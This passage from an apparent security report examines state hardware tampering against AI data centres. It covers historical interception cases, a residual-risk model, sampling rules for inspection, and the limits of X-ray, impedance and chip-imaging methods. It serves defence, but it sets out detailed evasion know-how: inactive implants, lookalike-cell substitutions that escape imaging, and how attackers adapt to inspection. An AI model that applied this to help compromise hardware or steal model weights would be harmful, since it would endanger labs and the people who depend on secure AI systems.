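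China is the state that most worries American writers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre components. The IAPS report on data-centre security, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, lists cables, cooling and power systems among the parts an attacker could alter before installation. It describes parts made in China as especially risky, but does not treat parts made elsewhere as safe.

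China's advantage is smaller for accelerators, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Power and cooling equipment never carries model weights, so China's control over making it is more useful for stopping a cluster than for stealing a model. China could also cause delays without tampering. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers will slow "mysteriously" as China diverts the equipment to its own sites.

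A state can tamper with hardware at the data centre as well as at the factory. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) focus on colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building. They say colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Short-term contractors often swap servers in these buildings, and a Chinese tenant's racks may be inches from an American company's. Shah and Feldman argue that planting a device there takes far less effort than a complicated hack, and is easier still outside the United States.

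They give no example of a tenant doing this, and a frontier lab's main training cluster is unlikely to share a hall with other tenants. The argument applies better to inference in rented space abroad, where altering a machine might be one of a state's cheaper options, although it is usually assumed to be one of the more expensive.

A state could also introduce altered hardware during maintenance. *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (National Academies, 2019) warns that US weapon systems get much less scrutiny once in service than during development, which makes spare parts a good way to introduce altered components. Large AI clusters also need a steady supply of spares because they have dozens of failures a day. An attacker who controls even one supplier of replacements may get many chances to slip in altered parts.

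### State operations made public before 2025

The clearest public account of a state intercepting network equipment is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In it, a manager describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" that contact the agency from inside the target's network, and sent the equipment on. The manager ranked these operations among the hacking unit's most productive because they placed access points in hard-to-reach networks in advance. One beacon contacted the agency only after several months, and the agency then used it to explore the network.

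Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) reported on the document that May and described a photograph of a team working on a Cisco router. The programme therefore stayed out of public view for about four years after the document was written, until a leak exposed it rather than a customer finding an implant.

The case is strong evidence that a state can routinely intercept shipments, but weaker evidence of residual tampering. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* points out that the document contains no information about implant techniques, so the beacons may have been altered firmware, which attestation can detect. The beacons also had to call home, which a well-isolated network could have prevented.

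Exposure hurt the manufacturer as well as the agency. According to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "implants"*, Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder. A state with a large technology industry has to consider that getting caught could hurt its own companies.

The best-known allegation about servers is much less certain. In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that a unit of China's army had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, giving it a way into the networks of many American companies. The companies denied it, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. The National Academies wrote the next year that nobody had corroborated the claim. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

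That absence counts heavily against the story, because tampering on that scale should have left many boards to find. An assessor should treat the report as an unproven allegation about something technically possible, and check whether apparent confirmations trace back to Bloomberg, since RAND's list of supply-chain examples includes a similar allegation.

Owning a manufacturer can be more useful than interception. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read messages from dozens of countries for decades. One purchase gave them access to many targets, and customers installed the weakened machines themselves. The customers had no trustworthy version to compare them with, because the manufacturer was part of the operation.

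The exploding pagers in Lebanon show what a state can do with goods it sells to its target. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had issued to its members blew up, killing and injuring people across the country. By most accounts, Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies. The operation relied on precise knowledge of the buyer, and the alterations stayed hidden for months. But a pager is far simpler than an AI server, and the explosives had to work only once. An implant that steals weights might have to operate unnoticed for years.

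### Cases from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of a hostile state planting a device in a server or other data-centre equipment. In the closest case, US officials enforcing their country's export controls hid location trackers in selected AI server shipments that they suspected were heading for China, according to a Reuters story in The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Two people in the supply chain described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers.

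The sources were anonymous, Dell said it was unaware of any such programme, and a location tracker is much simpler than an implant that reads data. Still, the account suggests that a government can put a device in a current AI server before the buyer receives it. Another source had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers, so people who expect a device and open the server can find at least some of them. A lab outside the United States should include American agencies among its possible attackers.

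The evidence about Chinese power equipment is vaguer. In 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. The story relied on two anonymous people, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. Schneier, in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "a weird story". An undocumented radio might be a spying device, or a part the manufacturer left in to avoid making two versions of the product. The report is a good reason for data centres with large battery systems to check for radios, but it is weak evidence of how often states add them.

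A case from August 2026 has better evidence but involves firmware. The security company VulnCheck found a hidden remote-control function in routers from the Chinese brand Zbtlink. According to WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026), VulnCheck found that the function was there from the factory and estimated that at least 100,000 units were affected. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone used it against customers. The maker denies installing a backdoor and says the function is for after-sales maintenance, according to ThreatCluster's *Zbtlink Routers Found with Backdoor Named ENDLESSDOORS* (2026).

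These are not data-centre products, and nobody altered them physically, but the case shows a related weakness in attestation. If a vendor ships a backdoor in its own firmware and also supplies the expected hashes, the measured hashes will match them.

Warnings about hardware tampering are more common than cases of it. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) wrote in October that compromising any one hardware component could let an attacker change a model's weights. An assessor should not count articles like this as incidents.

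### What a lack of public cases proves

Suppose states have carried out $n$ hardware operations against AI clusters, and each has an independent chance $r$ of becoming public. The chance of having no public case is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

If $r$ is 5%, this is 77% for five operations and 8% for fifty. Someone who first thought five and fifty were equally likely should now favour five by about ten to one. If $r$ is only 1%, the figures are 95% and 61%, and the same person should favour five by less than two to one. In both cases, silence is consistent with a handful of operations.

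There are good reasons to think $r$ is low, including testimony RAND gathered that the vast majority of known top-tier state attacks have stayed secret. RAND's list of attacks even includes a few advanced techniques for which it found no public evidence, because several experts testified that states had used them. But the testimony about secrecy covers attacks of every kind, and "vast majority" could mean 90% or 99%, so it doesn't settle whether hardware operations are common.

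Victims may also keep quiet or never find out. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities about a breach in 2023. Finding an altered part doesn't reveal who altered it, either. The National Academies cite a 2012 Senate inquiry that found more than 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the US military's supply chain, involving over a million parts. The Department of Defense lacked the resources to distinguish malicious parts from counterfeits sold for profit. A 2017 study for the department found no public example of a successful malicious insertion in its components, but this is weaker evidence that none had occurred if nobody could reliably recognise one.

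The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that mass tampering with AI servers is rare, because tampering with thousands of units gives thousands of owners a chance to find it. It is poor evidence about a single altered shipment to one lab, because targeted tampering can stay hidden for a long time. For example, the Soviet bugs that the United States found in its Moscow embassy's typewriters in Project GUNMAN had gone unnoticed for years.

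### Whether hardware matters before other routes close

One view is that hardware tampering is a minor worry today because states have easier ways in. Recent software cases strongly support this view. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat-intelligence teams, reported in February that a suspected Chinese group had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a Dell data-recovery product since at least mid-2024. The group used the flaw to move through networks and keep its access for more than a year, without needing anyone at a factory.

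Software can now provide some of the persistence that once made hardware tampering attractive. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* describes a state-sponsored backdoor that investigators found on a US federal agency's network. It survived firmware updates and ordinary restarts. Software flaws can also open the same management controllers that an implant might target, and a state that can enter that way has little reason to implant hardware. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from manufacturers including Dell, HPE and Supermicro. runZero's scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet.

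AI software has also had serious flaws. Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security, describes a 2025 flaw in an Nvidia toolkit that let a program escape its container, the isolated space it runs in, and take full control of the host machine. Major cloud providers used the toolkit in their AI services.

The opposing view is that hardware becomes the most likely route once a lab closes the others. The NSA article supports this, since the agency valued interception as a way into networks that were hard to enter remotely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes closing software routes with an SL5 facility that has fixed software, strict partitions, mathematical proofs for critical components, and data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. RAND says such sites can be built today with proven technology, although their limited connectivity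 makes them unsuitable for general use. An attacker who faces fixed and verified software has more reason to target the hardware supplier.

Hardware tampering probably makes up a larger share of the remaining risk as software improves, but calling it a state's most likely route goes too far once recruited insiders are considered. A recruited employee may still have legitimate access after the lab has fixed every known flaw, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk. Closing the network also makes an implant less useful, because it can't easily receive instructions or send data out. As software improves, recruited staff and altered hardware could become the two main concerns.

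IAPS offers some support for acting early. Drawing on interviews and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, it lists hardware supply-chain attacks as one of three neglected techniques, along with theft of model weights and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from power use or other emissions. It chose areas that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's capabilities or leave responsibility divided between vendors. Divided responsibility is a particular problem for tampering because the chip maker, server maker and site operator can each assume that another has checked a part. "Neglected" refers to the defences, so the list doesn't imply that the experts expect states to tamper with hardware more often than they use stolen passwords.

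Timing narrows the disagreement between the two views. A lab with exposed management controllers should fix those before it pays for X-rays of circuit boards. But although it can patch software later, it can't supervise the manufacture of a server it already owns. A server bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2028 or 2029, when the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach the highest security level. The lab therefore has to decide now what checks to make when buying hardware that will still be running then, even if tampering is a small part of today's risk.

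### AI and the supply of software flaws

AI that finds software flaws could move that date in either direction, because attackers can use it to find flaws faster and defenders can use it to remove flaws before anyone exploits them. ARI (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Anthropic's April 2026 account of one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a policy memo on what the model means for cyber security.

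The effect differs between products because some owners fix a larger share of flaws than others. Suppose an attacker finds 10 flaws in a product, and its owner independently finds and fixes 20% of all the flaws, leaving the attacker with 8. Now suppose AI raises the attacker's total to 50. If the owner also uses AI and fixes 90%, the attacker has 5 left, fewer than before. If the owner fixes only half, because the firmware is old or updates would interrupt training, the attacker has 25 left, about three times as many as before.

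Even 5 flaws are enough for an attacker who needs only one, so software routes can become much scarcer without disappearing. The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and fixes will remove more of the flaws the attacker holds.

The flaws in management controllers suggest that exploitable bugs in data-centre firmware are still plentiful. RAND wrote in 2024 that researchers were still reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate. A lab can use its own models to look for flaws in code it has written, but it often lacks the source code for its suppliers' firmware and has to wait for their patches. For now, AI has probably made software attacks easier wherever patching is slow. If suppliers start patching faster, states will have more reason to tamper with hardware, and that shift could happen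 before a lab can replace its servers.

### Writing the remaining risk as a product

An assessor can combine these judgements in one estimate of residual risk, the chance that tampering succeeds despite the lab's defences. The estimate needs a fixed period, such as the three years for which a lab expects to use a cluster. Then five things have to happen:

- $a$: a state makes a serious attempt against the lab.
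- $h$: the attempt includes hardware tampering.
- $s$: the altered part gets past purchasing checks and inspection and into service.
- $m$: it ends up in a position where it can reach the target data or computation.
- $e$: it achieves its aim before the lab finds it.

Each factor is the chance of that event given all the earlier ones, and the residual risk is

$$R = a\,h\,s\,m\,e.$$

The conditions for theft or sabotage in earlier sections are part of $m$ and $e$, so multiplying by them separately would count them twice. RAND's feasibility scores don't correspond to any single factor, because they include an attacker's willingness to go ahead.

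With illustrative values for a lab that does little inspection, the result is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 1.1\%.$$

If better inspection cuts $s$ from 0.8 to 0.4 and isolation cuts $e$ from 0.3 to 0.05, the risk falls to about 0.09%, a twelfth of its previous value. None of these inputs has been measured. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the reduced risk could be anywhere from 0.003% to 2.9%.

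The formula allows for dependence between the factors, but people often fill it in as if there were none. For example, half of all tampering operations might come from an ordinary team, with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01 for $s$, $m$ and $e$, and half from an excellent team, with values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.09. The averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.05, the same values as in the lower estimate. But an altered part that has passed inspection is seven times as likely to have come from the excellent team as from the ordinary one, so the averages for $m$ and $e$ are too low for such parts. Calculating each team's chances separately and then averaging them gives a total of 0.23% instead of 0.09%.

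An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem, because a defence can change factors other than the one it was meant to reduce. The table starts from the lab with better inspection and isolation and varies how the attacker responds.

| Attacker's response | $a$ | $h$ | $s$ | $m$ | $e$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09% |
| Alters a part that inspectors can't check well | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18% |
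| Turns to hardware because software routes have closed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24% |
| Does both | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.48% |
| Gives up on theft and sabotages training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.54% |

The risk from sabotage is six times the original estimate because limits on outgoing data don't stop a chip from computing wrong answers. A lab should therefore estimate theft and sabotage separately, each with its own value of $e$.

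Comparisons between defences are more reliable than the totals. The twelvefold reduction comes only from halving $s$ and cutting $e$ to a sixth, so it would be the same whether the chance of a serious attempt were 3% or 90%. An assessor can therefore compare inspection with isolation without knowing a foreign government's intentions, provided the comparison also accounts for how the attacker would respond to each.

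## Inspecting hardware before and after installation

Inspection lowers the chance that an altered part gets past the buyer and into service, which is one factor in the risk estimate. The lab first obtains trusted reference units to compare others with and decides which deliveries to examine. Inspectors check those deliveries without damaging them, take a few units apart, and quarantine anything that differs from the reference. They repeat some of the checks once the equipment is running. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has published a history of its Cold War search for bugged typewriters, which followed most of these steps.

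### Project GUNMAN

In 1983 the United States learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet implant in equipment at one of its own embassies. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that the American embassy in Moscow was probably a target too. In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a secret plan to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and ship the old equipment to the United States for examination (Maneki, 2012, *Learning from the Enemy*).

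The NSA first X-rayed and took apart every replacement item and stored the results in a library, so that it could check the same machines for tampering when they came back from Moscow. The embassy had no central inventory, and diagrams of its equipment often didn't match the machines it had received.

About 25 people then searched the old equipment, six days a week. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the images with known standards. They started with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM typewriter, X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning the engineers argued about whether it was a bug, because some typewriters had memory that could explain extra circuits. The number of circuits in such an odd place convinced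 them that it was.

Six of the 44 typewriters brought home had implants. The NSA trained people from other agencies to inspect the rest, and they found seven more in Moscow and three in Leningrad. The first typewriter with an implant had reached Moscow in 1976, almost eight years earlier.

Earlier inspections had missed the implants. In 1978 a technician X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power system, assuming any change would be there, but the implants of that period ran on batteries. Radio sweeps failed because the implants transmitted in very short bursts and the Soviets could switch them off when inspectors were nearby. An inspection method is therefore much more useful if it can detect inactive implants.

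The NSA could buy only 50 new typewriters, so it replaced those in the most sensitive parts of the embassy. The embassy needed about 250. A random choice of 44 would have contained about two of the 13 bugged machines in Moscow instead of six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that inspectors should examine the most valuable positions more heavily and not rely on random sampling alone.

### Obtaining reference units

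Most inspection methods look for differences from a reference, so a bad reference can make them useless. A lab can get a reference directly from the manufacturer, or take one unit apart and work out what everything in it does, as Zhu, Shan and colleagues suggest in *PDNPulse* (2022), a study of electrical tests for circuit boards. The lab should buy several units, at different times and from different sellers, because an attacker who intercepted one shipment is unlikely to have reached them all. Comparing these units also shows how much normal ones vary. Manufacturers sometimes switch suppliers for a small component, so each version of a board needs its own references.

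None of this helps if the attacker works at the factory and alters every unit, which was the problem Crypto AG's customers had. The lab then needs a different reference, such as the design files that the chip designer sent to the factory. Comparing the chips with these files reveals changes made during manufacture, but not a backdoor that was already in the design. A lab that buys GPUs would normally have to negotiate access to the files, or pay an independent laboratory to do the comparison under the designer's supervision.

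### How many units to inspect

Suppose an attacker has altered $k$ units in a delivery and the lab inspects a randomly chosen share $f$. Let $s$ be the sensitivity of the inspection, the chance that it reveals the alteration in a unit that inspectors examine. (In the risk estimate, $s$ meant the chance of getting past inspection.) Inspectors find any particular altered unit with probability $fs$ and miss it with probability $1-fs$. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is about

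$$1-(1-fs)^k.$$

The true figure is slightly higher when $k$ is more than one, because inspectors don't examine the same unit twice. Setting the formula to 95% and solving for $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{1-0.05^{1/k}}{s}.$$

The table shows the share a lab has to inspect for 95% confidence. The first row corresponds to one rack of 72 accelerators.

| Altered units | Perfect sensitivity | 70% sensitivity | 20% sensitivity |
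|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | Impossible; inspecting everything gives 89% |
| 1 | 95% | Impossible; inspecting everything gives 70% | Impossible; inspecting everything gives 20% |

A lab can sensibly aim to find one altered unit, because it will then know what to look for in the others, as the NSA did after July 1984.

The share of units the lab must inspect depends on how many were altered, not on the size of the order, so larger orders require more inspections. With ten altered units among 100,000, the lab would have to inspect about 26,000. Bulk tampering is much easier to find. If the attacker has altered 1% of all units, a random sample of 299 is enough for an order of any size.

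The earlier risk estimate relied on the assumption that better inspection could cut the chance of tampering getting past it from 80% to 40%. That would be hard to achieve if only one unit were altered, because the lab would have to inspect every unit with a method that catches 60% of alterations, or inspect 60% of units with a method that catches every alteration.

Assuming that misses are independent also overstates the lab's chance of detecting tampering, since an attacker will often put the same implant in every altered unit. Suppose the inspection method either always reveals this implant or never does, with equal probability. Its average sensitivity is 50%, and the formula gives a 95% chance of detection if 72 units are altered and the lab inspects 8% of the order. The real chance is about 50%, and inspecting more units won't raise it, though adding a second method that works on a different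 principle might.

### Making a targeted attack harder

A state with good intelligence will try to alter one or two units instead of 72. Inspecting only a sample of units is a weak defense against such an attack, but the lab can make a small operation unlikely to succeed.

Allocating servers at random after delivery forces an attacker to alter more of them, which makes the tampering easier to find. If the lab picks a random tenth of an order for the weight enclave, a single altered server has a 10% chance of being placed there. To have a 90% chance of placing at least one, the attacker must alter 22 servers. A lab that inspects 13% of the order with perfect sensitivity has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 22. To have the same chance of finding a single altered server, it would have to inspect 95% of the order. The supplier must have no control over how the lab selects the servers.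 The lab can still inspect the chosen tenth more closely before installing it.

Anonymous buying can hinder tampering before the hardware reaches inspection. If a state can't tell which servers are going to the lab, it has to alter more of them or risk missing its target. A lab can't buy 100,000 accelerators anonymously, because the vendor will know who is buying, but it could plausibly hide its name when it buys reference units, spare network cards, cables or a few dozen servers.

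The lab should also choose its inspection sample secretly and only after delivery. A supplier that picks the sample, or knows which serial numbers inspectors will open, can make sure those units are clean.

### Inspecting without damage

The methods differ in the size of change they can reveal.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual comparison | Added, missing or swapped parts; signs of drilling or new solder | Anything under or inside a component, or inside the board | Cheap equipment, but slow without software to compare photographs |
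| X-ray and CT | Parts hidden under components, in housings or between board layers | Changes to a chip's circuits | A scanner and trained staff; many images for each server |
| Board impedance | Added chips and resistors; substituted chips | Small changes to circuits inside a chip; areas the probes don't cover | About $20 for each probe, plus a network analyser |
| Power draw or emissions of a chip | Large hardware Trojans | Small ones | No damage, but needs a reference chip |
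| Imaging of opened chips | Added or replaced logic cells | Cells that look alike; changes to the silicon's chemistry | 23 to 53 hours of imaging for 1 to 2 square millimetres; destroys the chip |

Visual comparison is the natural first step because a cluster contains thousands of boards that should be identical. Software can line up photographs of two boards and mark the differences. But to see a board's whole surface, inspectors have to remove heat sinks or cooling plates, which takes time and can cause faults. According to Maneki, NSA analysts who had studied the implant from the allied embassy expected that visual searches would normally fail unless very well-trained technicians did them.

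X-rays show what lies under a component or inside a housing. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, which helps separate the overlapping layers of a board. Resolution limits what these images can show. If a detector 4,000 pixels wide covers a board 400 millimetres wide, each pixel represents 0.1 millimetres. An added chip in a package 3 millimetres wide covers about 30 pixels and should be visible to someone with a reference image. A circuit feature of 28 nanometres is over 3,500 times smaller than a pixel. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that X-ray tomography can image the circuits inside a chip, but so far only with a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

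Electrical measurements can find changes that are hard to see. Zhu and colleagues measure the impedance of a board's power wiring, or how strongly it resists alternating current at each frequency. Almost any added chip needs power, and connecting it to the wiring changes the impedance. The inspector touches probes to several points on the switched-off board, sweeps through frequencies from 300 kHz to 3 GHz, and compares the resulting impedance curve with those of genuine boards. A board fails if its curve differs from theirs by more than genuine boards normally differ from one another.

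Researchers tested the method on five genuine Arduino Due boards, which are small hobbyist computers, and five with added Trojan circuits. The method detected all five altered boards and raised no false alarms. It also distinguished genuine boards from ones with recycled main chips in two more complex designs, each with six layers and more than 100 components.

These samples are too small to establish high sensitivity. At 95% confidence, detecting five out of five is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 55%, and no false alarms on five genuine boards is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%. AI server boards are also much more complicated than those tested. On the Arduino, the team measured one of four voltage domains, the areas of a board with their own regulated supply. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring several to avoid blind spots, and even a small single-board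 computer they describe has 17. They exclude Trojans made purely by changing a chip's internal structure from their threat model.

Inspectors can look for hardware Trojans by comparing a chip's power draw or emissions with those of a reference chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the typical detection limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even at the more sensitive end of that range, a Trojan with fewer than 8 million transistors would escape detection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) estimates that a circuit able to check digital signatures needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Measurements have probably improved since 2015, but detecting a circuit that small would require about a 200-fold improvement.

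### Opening chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the best public evidence on how sensitive chip imaging is. The team had four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and their design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one researcher made ten small changes to each design file. The others then searched for the differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

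The team ground and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip to reach the logic circuits, then photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software matched each picture to the design and checked the standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logic operation.

| Feature size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
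| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software took another two to five hours per chip. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The team expected that a clean room and microscopes designed for chips would improve the results.

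Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in March 2026 to find out whether better equipment would be enough. They compared the patterns of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images, for pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with matching patterns at 28 nanometres, one at 40, none at 65 and one at 90. Most of the very similar pairs contain cells that give opposite outputs.

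Their improved software found all 40 of the original changes. When they tested it on the most similar pairs of cells, it missed most substitutions among the five matching pairs at 28 nanometres. The method's detection rate at the same feature size can therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on whether the attacker chooses cells at random or chooses ones that look alike. A lab planning for a state attacker should use the lower figure.

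In the 28-nanometre version of a simulated design for a simple processor, Dorschel and colleagues disabled the checks that keep ordinary programs away from protected memory by replacing only two cells. They assumed an attacker who can only swap one standard cell for another, but a malicious factory could also change the silicon's doping, the added impurities that control how transistors behave. Ordinary images may not reveal doping changes. More specialised microscopy can reveal some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

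They propose a cheaper defence, in which the chip designer identifies the lookalike cells in advance and avoids using them, with little loss of speed or space. A lab that commissions its own chips can require this, but one that buys GPUs can only ask the vendor to do it.

### Applying the results to AI accelerators

AI accelerators, which Petrie describes as made with processes below 7 nanometres, have much smaller features than any chip in the 2023 experiment. The trend down to 28 nanometres is discouraging but uneven, since the 65-nanometre library has more highly similar cells than the 40-nanometre one. The choice of library therefore matters as well as the feature size, and nobody can infer the sensitivity for a current accelerator from these four chips.

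*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a 7-nanometre exercise in which four teams with 23 chip designers tried to secure chip layouts against Trojans before manufacture, while three experts tried to insert them. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The exercise did not measure whether inspectors could find a Trojan afterwards, but its results are a reason to inspect even chips that look too densely packed to alter.

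Chip size is also a problem. At the rate of the 28-nanometre experiment, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to image an 800-square-millimetre chip, about as large as the biggest accelerators. Halving the pixel width to see smaller features would quadruple that time. At the experiment's false-alarm rate, inspection would wrongly flag about 300,000 cells. Faster microscopes and better software would reduce both figures. A lab could also limit imaging to critical areas, such as the root of trust and the memory controllers, but it would then miss a Trojan anywhere else.

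Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of AI chips to find unauthorised changes. This is most useful against a factory alteration that affects every chip of a design, because opening one chip can then be enough to find it. It does little against interception, because even if the inspection detects every altered chip it examines, opening five randomly chosen chips gives 95% confidence of finding an alteration only if at least 45% of the chips have it. X-rays and board measurements are better suited to intercepted shipments, since inspectors can check many units and still install them.

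### Measuring sensitivity with planted test units

A lab can measure its inspectors' sensitivity, $s$, by secretly adding altered units to the ones they examine. If they find 14 out of 20, the estimate of $s$ is 70%. For the lab to be 95% confident that $s$ is at least 90%, the inspectors must catch all of 29 altered units. To show with the same confidence that $s$ is at least 95%, they must catch all of 59. The lab can estimate the false alarm rate from the share of clean units that inspectors flag in the same trial.

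Alterations used to test an inspection don't have to work. *Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, a set of experiments inspired by Bloomberg's report on Supermicro, used non-functional devices and took optical and X-ray pictures of them to illustrate how hard such changes are to detect. An inert part is safer to have in the building than a working implant, and it tests visual and X-ray checks just as well. Electrical tests need a part that draws on the board's wiring as a working implant would.

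A separate team should design the test units, and inspectors shouldn't know when one is coming. The lab must also keep a record of every unit it alters and make sure none goes into service.

Occasional planted units also help keep inspectors alert, since inspectors in an AI lab may examine thousands of boards without ever encountering a real implant. The technician who found the first GUNMAN bug said he could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays day after day. The NSA offered a $5,000 bonus for finding a bug.

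The measured sensitivity applies only to the kinds of alteration tested. In the chip experiment, sensitivity was far higher for random changes than for lookalike cells. A lab should therefore report sensitivity separately for each kind of alteration and ask its testers to include the changes they think inspectors are most likely to miss.

### Handling anomalies

Most anomalies will be false alarms. Suppose that ten units out of 100,000 are altered, and inspectors examine 26,000 with a method that detects every altered unit but also flags 1% of clean ones. On average, they will find two or three altered units and raise about 260 false alarms. If staff learn to dismiss anomalies as new component versions, they may dismiss the altered units too.

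Inspectors should therefore follow every anomaly with a quick second check that uses a different method. They can X-ray a board whose impedance looks wrong, or compare it with a second reference unit. The manufacturer may be able to explain an unfamiliar part, but the lab should check the explanation against other units of the same version. Until the lab has an answer, it should keep the unit switched off and the rest of the shipment out of the cluster.

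If the anomaly still has no innocent explanation, the lab needs to preserve the evidence. Inspectors should photograph and X-ray the unit before taking anything off it, and not send it back to the supplier. The NSA examined its typewriters methodically to avoid destroying evidence. Its engineers compared bugged and clean machines side by side as they took them apart, and learned how the implant worked and which features to look for elsewhere.

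How much the lab can learn about the damage depends on its records. After GUNMAN, the FBI couldn't establish when the bugged typewriters had arrived, where they had been kept or who had used them, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. An AI lab should keep records that link each component's serial number to its shipment, its positions in the cluster and the jobs the component ran, and should keep them for as long as a theft could still matter.

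### Inspecting again after installation

An attacker can alter a clean unit during maintenance. By then, the lab can compare each machine with its own photographs, X-rays and electrical measurements from the day it arrived. This is more reliable than comparing it with another unit because it removes the normal variation between units, although ageing and repairs will still cause some changes.

Occasional spot checks are slow to find an implant. If a lab inspects a random 2% of its servers each month, and each inspection has a 70% chance of detecting an altered server, finding a particular one takes about 71 months on average, which may be longer than the lab keeps the server. RAND's weekly inspection of every device at SL5 would be far faster, but a weekly check can hardly include X-rays or removing cooling plates. A lab could reserve fuller inspections for machines already out for repair,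 every returning or replacement part, and a random selection of machines in the most sensitive positions.

Sensors could detect tampering between inspections. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) cites a demonstration in which radio waves reflected inside the case of a running 19-inch server revealed tampering. It also cites work that detects probing of a board's data lines from changes in their impedance, which is closer to detecting a memory interposer. Neither method can show whether the machine had already been tampered with when it arrived. The paper also notes that published research on tamper detection is relatively scarce, partly because companies keep their methods secret, and that attackers have bypassed the sensors in some chips and payment terminals.

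Sensors inside a chip package may eventually check its other parts for tampering. In *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025), one trusted chiplet varies its own power draw and measures how the shared power supply responds. A change to a neighbouring chiplet, or to the silicon base that connects them, alters the response even if the change is an inactive circuit. Each check uses randomly chosen frequencies and sensors, so an attacker can't simply replay an old response.

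The demonstration used an FPGA, a chip that its owner can reconfigure, so the sensors could be added after manufacture. A GPU's owner can't do this, so its maker would have to build the sensors in. The method also needs a chiplet that the attacker hasn't altered and a measurement from a clean package. It would be most useful for detecting changes made after delivery or by a dishonest supplier of one chiplet, and least useful against whoever assembles the whole package.

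### The inspection controls in the SL5 draft

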